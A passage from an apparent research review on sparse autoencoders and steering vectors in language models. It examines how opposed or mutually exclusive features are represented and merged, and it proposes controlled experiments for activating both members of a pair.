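The high specificities don't show that steering leaves the opposed partner unchanged. Each feature was on by itself in the ablation tests, and the audit didn't test interactions between features that are on together. When the partner is off, its readout is already 0, so the ReLU hides any further downward push. Averaging can also hide damage to a single feature. Suppose an edit raises its target by 1 and reduces one other feature from 0.8 to 0, leaving the remaining 30 unchanged. The average change in the non-target features is 0.8/31, so the specificity is still about 39, roughly the median for the well-trained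 SAE.

It is also unclear whether the SAE had only one latent on each axis, since it had 128 latents for 22 features. If it had learned two opposite latents, matching that ignores the sign of the cosine could still have assigned both features to whichever latent was slightly better aligned. Finding the latent with the highest signed cosine to feature 8 would settle this. The steering result would stand either way, but a second latent that responded to feature 8 would make that feature easy to monitor.

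Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, an independent researcher, conducted the audit. Its read and write results come from one training run with one seed, so the exact specificities could easily change in another run. The sign pattern is more likely to recur because it follows from the geometry whenever an SAE has one non-negative latent on an antipodal axis.

### The check on GPT-2

Bal also applied the method to a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small. The feature directions in GPT-2 aren't known, so Bal estimated one for each of 83 concepts, using eight prompts about the concept and eight that weren't, and lowered the required cosine from 0.9 to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, but for one of them the matched latent was never active. The median specificity was 1.6 for ablation, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3, and 2.2 for steering.

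Several concepts often had the same nearest latent. Latent 14149 was the nearest match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive cosines for some and negative cosines for others. The mixed signs look a little like the antipodal pairs in the toy model, but the cosines were only 0.30 to 0.70 in size. Two concepts whose cosines with a latent are 0.7 and −0.7 can have a cosine with each other anywhere from −1 to about 0.02, so they may well be perpendicular. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* leaves open whether the shared latents reflect opposition, poor estimates of the concept directions, or latents that respond to many subjects.

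### A dial that turns both ways

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* provides better evidence from language models. After the blinded audit of what the two sides of each latent meant, the researchers tested how each side affects the model's output. They set each of 146 audited latents to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive for that latent, in 12 held-out contexts where it was active. For the two extreme values, they recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their score is the negative of the correlation between the two sets of changes, so it is 1 if the two edits have exactly opposite effects and −1 if they have the same effect.

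| What the researchers edited | Score |
|---|---|
| One signed latent of the sign-aware SAE | 0.83 on average, 0.52 to 0.97 across sites |
| One signed latent of AbsTopK | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| A random direction and its reverse, with edits of matching size | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| Two nearly opposite latents of a gated SAE | −0.38 to −0.71 |

Steering a single signed latent in its two directions therefore produced opposite effects, but steering with pairs of "opposite" latents did not. The random directions help explain the difference. Each is exactly opposite to its reverse, but these pairs still got a negative score, so the score must depend on more than geometry.

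The effect of any edit has a part that reverses when the edit reverses and a part that stays the same, such as general damage to the text. Let V₁ be the variance of the first part across the vocabulary and V₂ the variance of the second. If the two parts are uncorrelated, the score is

(V₁ − V₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

A score of 0.83 means about nine-tenths of the variance reverses, compared with only about 15% to 31% for the pairs of opposite latents. The network responded to those pairs much as it did to random directions, and the two edits in each pair mostly did the same damage.

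The selection of the pairs may have contributed to this. They were chosen for their negative cosines, whereas the signed latents were sampled from those that were active in both directions. A pair can be nearly opposite and still lie on an axis that has little effect on later layers.

The results for signed latents support merging opposed features in a causal graph, because one variable captured effects in both directions. But in the audit, the two sides were usually unrelated in meaning, so the merged variable would often connect two arbitrary things. The results for the pairs are a reason not to merge latents based on their cosine alone. It seems better to leave them separate until an intervention shows that they have opposite effects.

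*From Stories to Features* (2026) supports merging on a larger scale and with concepts that do have opposite meanings. The researchers used one vector for each of 1,035 pairs of opposed features, adding it to the activation to steer towards one pole and subtracting it to steer towards the other. They tested each pair on 24 prompts about its theme that favoured neither pole, and the vectors steered models from three families. However, a single vector cannot steer towards both poles at once, because adding it and subtracting it by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged.

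### Several exclusive pairs at once

An SAE may not find the variable formed by merging two exclusive features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* includes a synthetic test with sixteen pairs of mutually exclusive features. Each pair had its own axis, along which its two features pointed in opposite directions, and all sixteen axes lay in one plane. The SAE had sixteen signed latents, one for each pair.

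The researchers counted a pair as consolidated if a single latent lay close to the pair's axis and its sign matched the active member. Pairs were consolidated when only one was active at a time, but with two or more active, the consolidation rate fell below 5%. The latents retained some information about the signs, since the best latent for each pair had a correlation of about 0.55 with the pair's true signed value.

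This failure is unsurprising given the geometry. When only one pair is active, the activation lies on one of sixteen lines, which identifies the pair. When two are active, the activation can lie anywhere in the plane, and any two of the sixteen pairs can produce it with suitable values, which gives 120 possible explanations. Sixteen pairs in two dimensions are far more crowded than 22 features in eight, so the test may exaggerate how often this failure would occur in a wider layer.

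Merging is still correct for the process that generated the data, where each pair was one signed variable, but it doesn't fully describe the activation. The sixteen signed projections all depend on the same two numbers, so fourteen independent constraints connect them. A graph of this activation would need either merged pairs with constraints between them or simply one variable for each of the two dimensions.

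### Turning on both in a language model

The obvious experiment is to turn on both features of a mutually exclusive pair in a language model and examine its output. No published experiment seems to do this with pairs chosen for their exclusivity and with controls that could explain the result. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* drove its opposite latents in opposition and never turned both on at once.

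The closest work steers models towards two personality traits at once. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted a vector for each of 19 traits, including "optimistic" and "somber", by comparing responses that did and didn't express the trait. For each of the 171 pairs of traits, they then added the two vectors together in the model Qwen3-8B. Another model scored how strongly the output expressed each trait, from 0 to 100, and they compared these scores with the scores from steering towards that trait alone.

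| Outcome | Number of pairs | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 64 | Both traits stay above 50 and neither falls by more than 20 |
| Dominant | 67 | One trait stays strong and the other falls by more than 20 |
| Destructive | 40 | Both traits fall by more than 20 |

All 40 destructive pairs came from the 120 in which the unsteered model showed neither trait strongly. Exact cancellation would produce this outcome by returning the model to its ordinary behaviour. But the list contains only a few obvious opposites, so most of the 40 pairs probably have another cause. Two strong edits might push the activation too far. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help to test this, but Zeng and colleagues say they didn't do so.

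Steering with two vectors may overload the network even when their traits don't conflict. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two vectors at once reduced the traits' expression by at least 15% with every method tested. Many outputs were somewhat incoherent, and one trait often dominated. Coherence could help distinguish overloading from cancellation. If the vectors cancel, the output should be as coherent as an unsteered model's, but if they overload the network, it should be less coherent.

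Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) prove in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* that if two trait vectors have a negative cosine, adding the first at full strength and the second at any strength can't express both traits well. Their proof assumes that trait scores respond almost linearly to small changes in the activation. They call such traits contradictory, but their definition depends only on the cosine, so even unrelated features such as marine biology and abstract algebra would count if their directions were opposed.

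The trade-off depends on keeping the first vector's strength fixed. At 120°, raising the second vector's strength from 1 to 1.5 brings its trait to full effect but lowers the first trait from half to a quarter. Scaling up both vectors together avoids this at any angle below 180°. In the linear calculation, both traits reach full effect at a strength of 2 for 120° and about 7.5 for 150°, which may be too large for the linear approximation to hold.

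### Designing the missing experiment

Activating both features of a mutually exclusive pair with opposite directions would be uninformative by itself, because the vectors would cancel regardless of what the features meant. The experiment needs four kinds of pair, matched for frequency and for how well each vector works alone.

| Pair | If the directions merely cancel | If later layers also enforce exclusivity |
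|---|---|---|
| Exclusive, opposite directions | Neither | Neither |
| Compatible, opposite directions | Neither | Neither |
| Exclusive, perpendicular directions | Both | One or neither |
| Compatible, perpendicular directions | Both | Both |

Only the third row distinguishes the two hypotheses. "Bird" and "fish" would be a reasonable pair to test if their directions were nearly perpendicular in the layer under study. The prompt could describe one animal in a tank or two animals in separate tanks. If later layers enforce exclusivity for a single animal, the joint edit should produce "both" only when the prompt describes two animals.

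The researchers should use several neutral baselines, as in the angle measurements proposed earlier, because a single vector from "bird" to "fish" would make the two opposite by construction. Contrasting a trait with its absence carries a similar risk, since responses that avoid optimism may well be gloomy.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) steered models towards two compatible concepts at once, such as a political position and a sentiment, and had them choose among four answers in random order. One answer matched both concepts, one matched only the first, one matched only the second, and one was neutral. The same format would suit joint edits of opposed features because it would distinguish "both" from "neither". An experiment could then compare every joint edit with each single edit and with no edit.

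Random vectors are a necessary control, but they should have the same length as the combined edit. If the edit adds two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.9, its length is about 0.45. Random vectors of length 1 would disturb the network more than the combined edit does, and could make a real effect look small. The researchers should also vary the strength of the edit, because nearly opposite vectors don't fully cancel, and what remains grows with the strength.

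A harder problem is that two mutually exclusive features may never be active together in natural text, so successfully activating both may create an activation that the network has never had. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper calls such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. A pernicious departure can even produce the expected answer through those unusual pathways.

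Measuring how far the edited activations are from natural ones would help, but it wouldn't show what kind of departure the edit caused. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. The best available control is probably a set of feature pairs that are compatible but rarely active together. If the joint edit fails for exclusive pairs but works for these, unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for the failure.

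A language model has a separate activation for each token, so two opposed features cancel only when they are at the same token. The researchers should therefore also add one vector at the first animal's word and the other at the second animal's word, and compare the results with those from ordinary texts that mention both animals. If opposed features produce "both" at different tokens but "neither" at the same token, the graph can merge them within each token's activation and still keep separate variables for the two animals.
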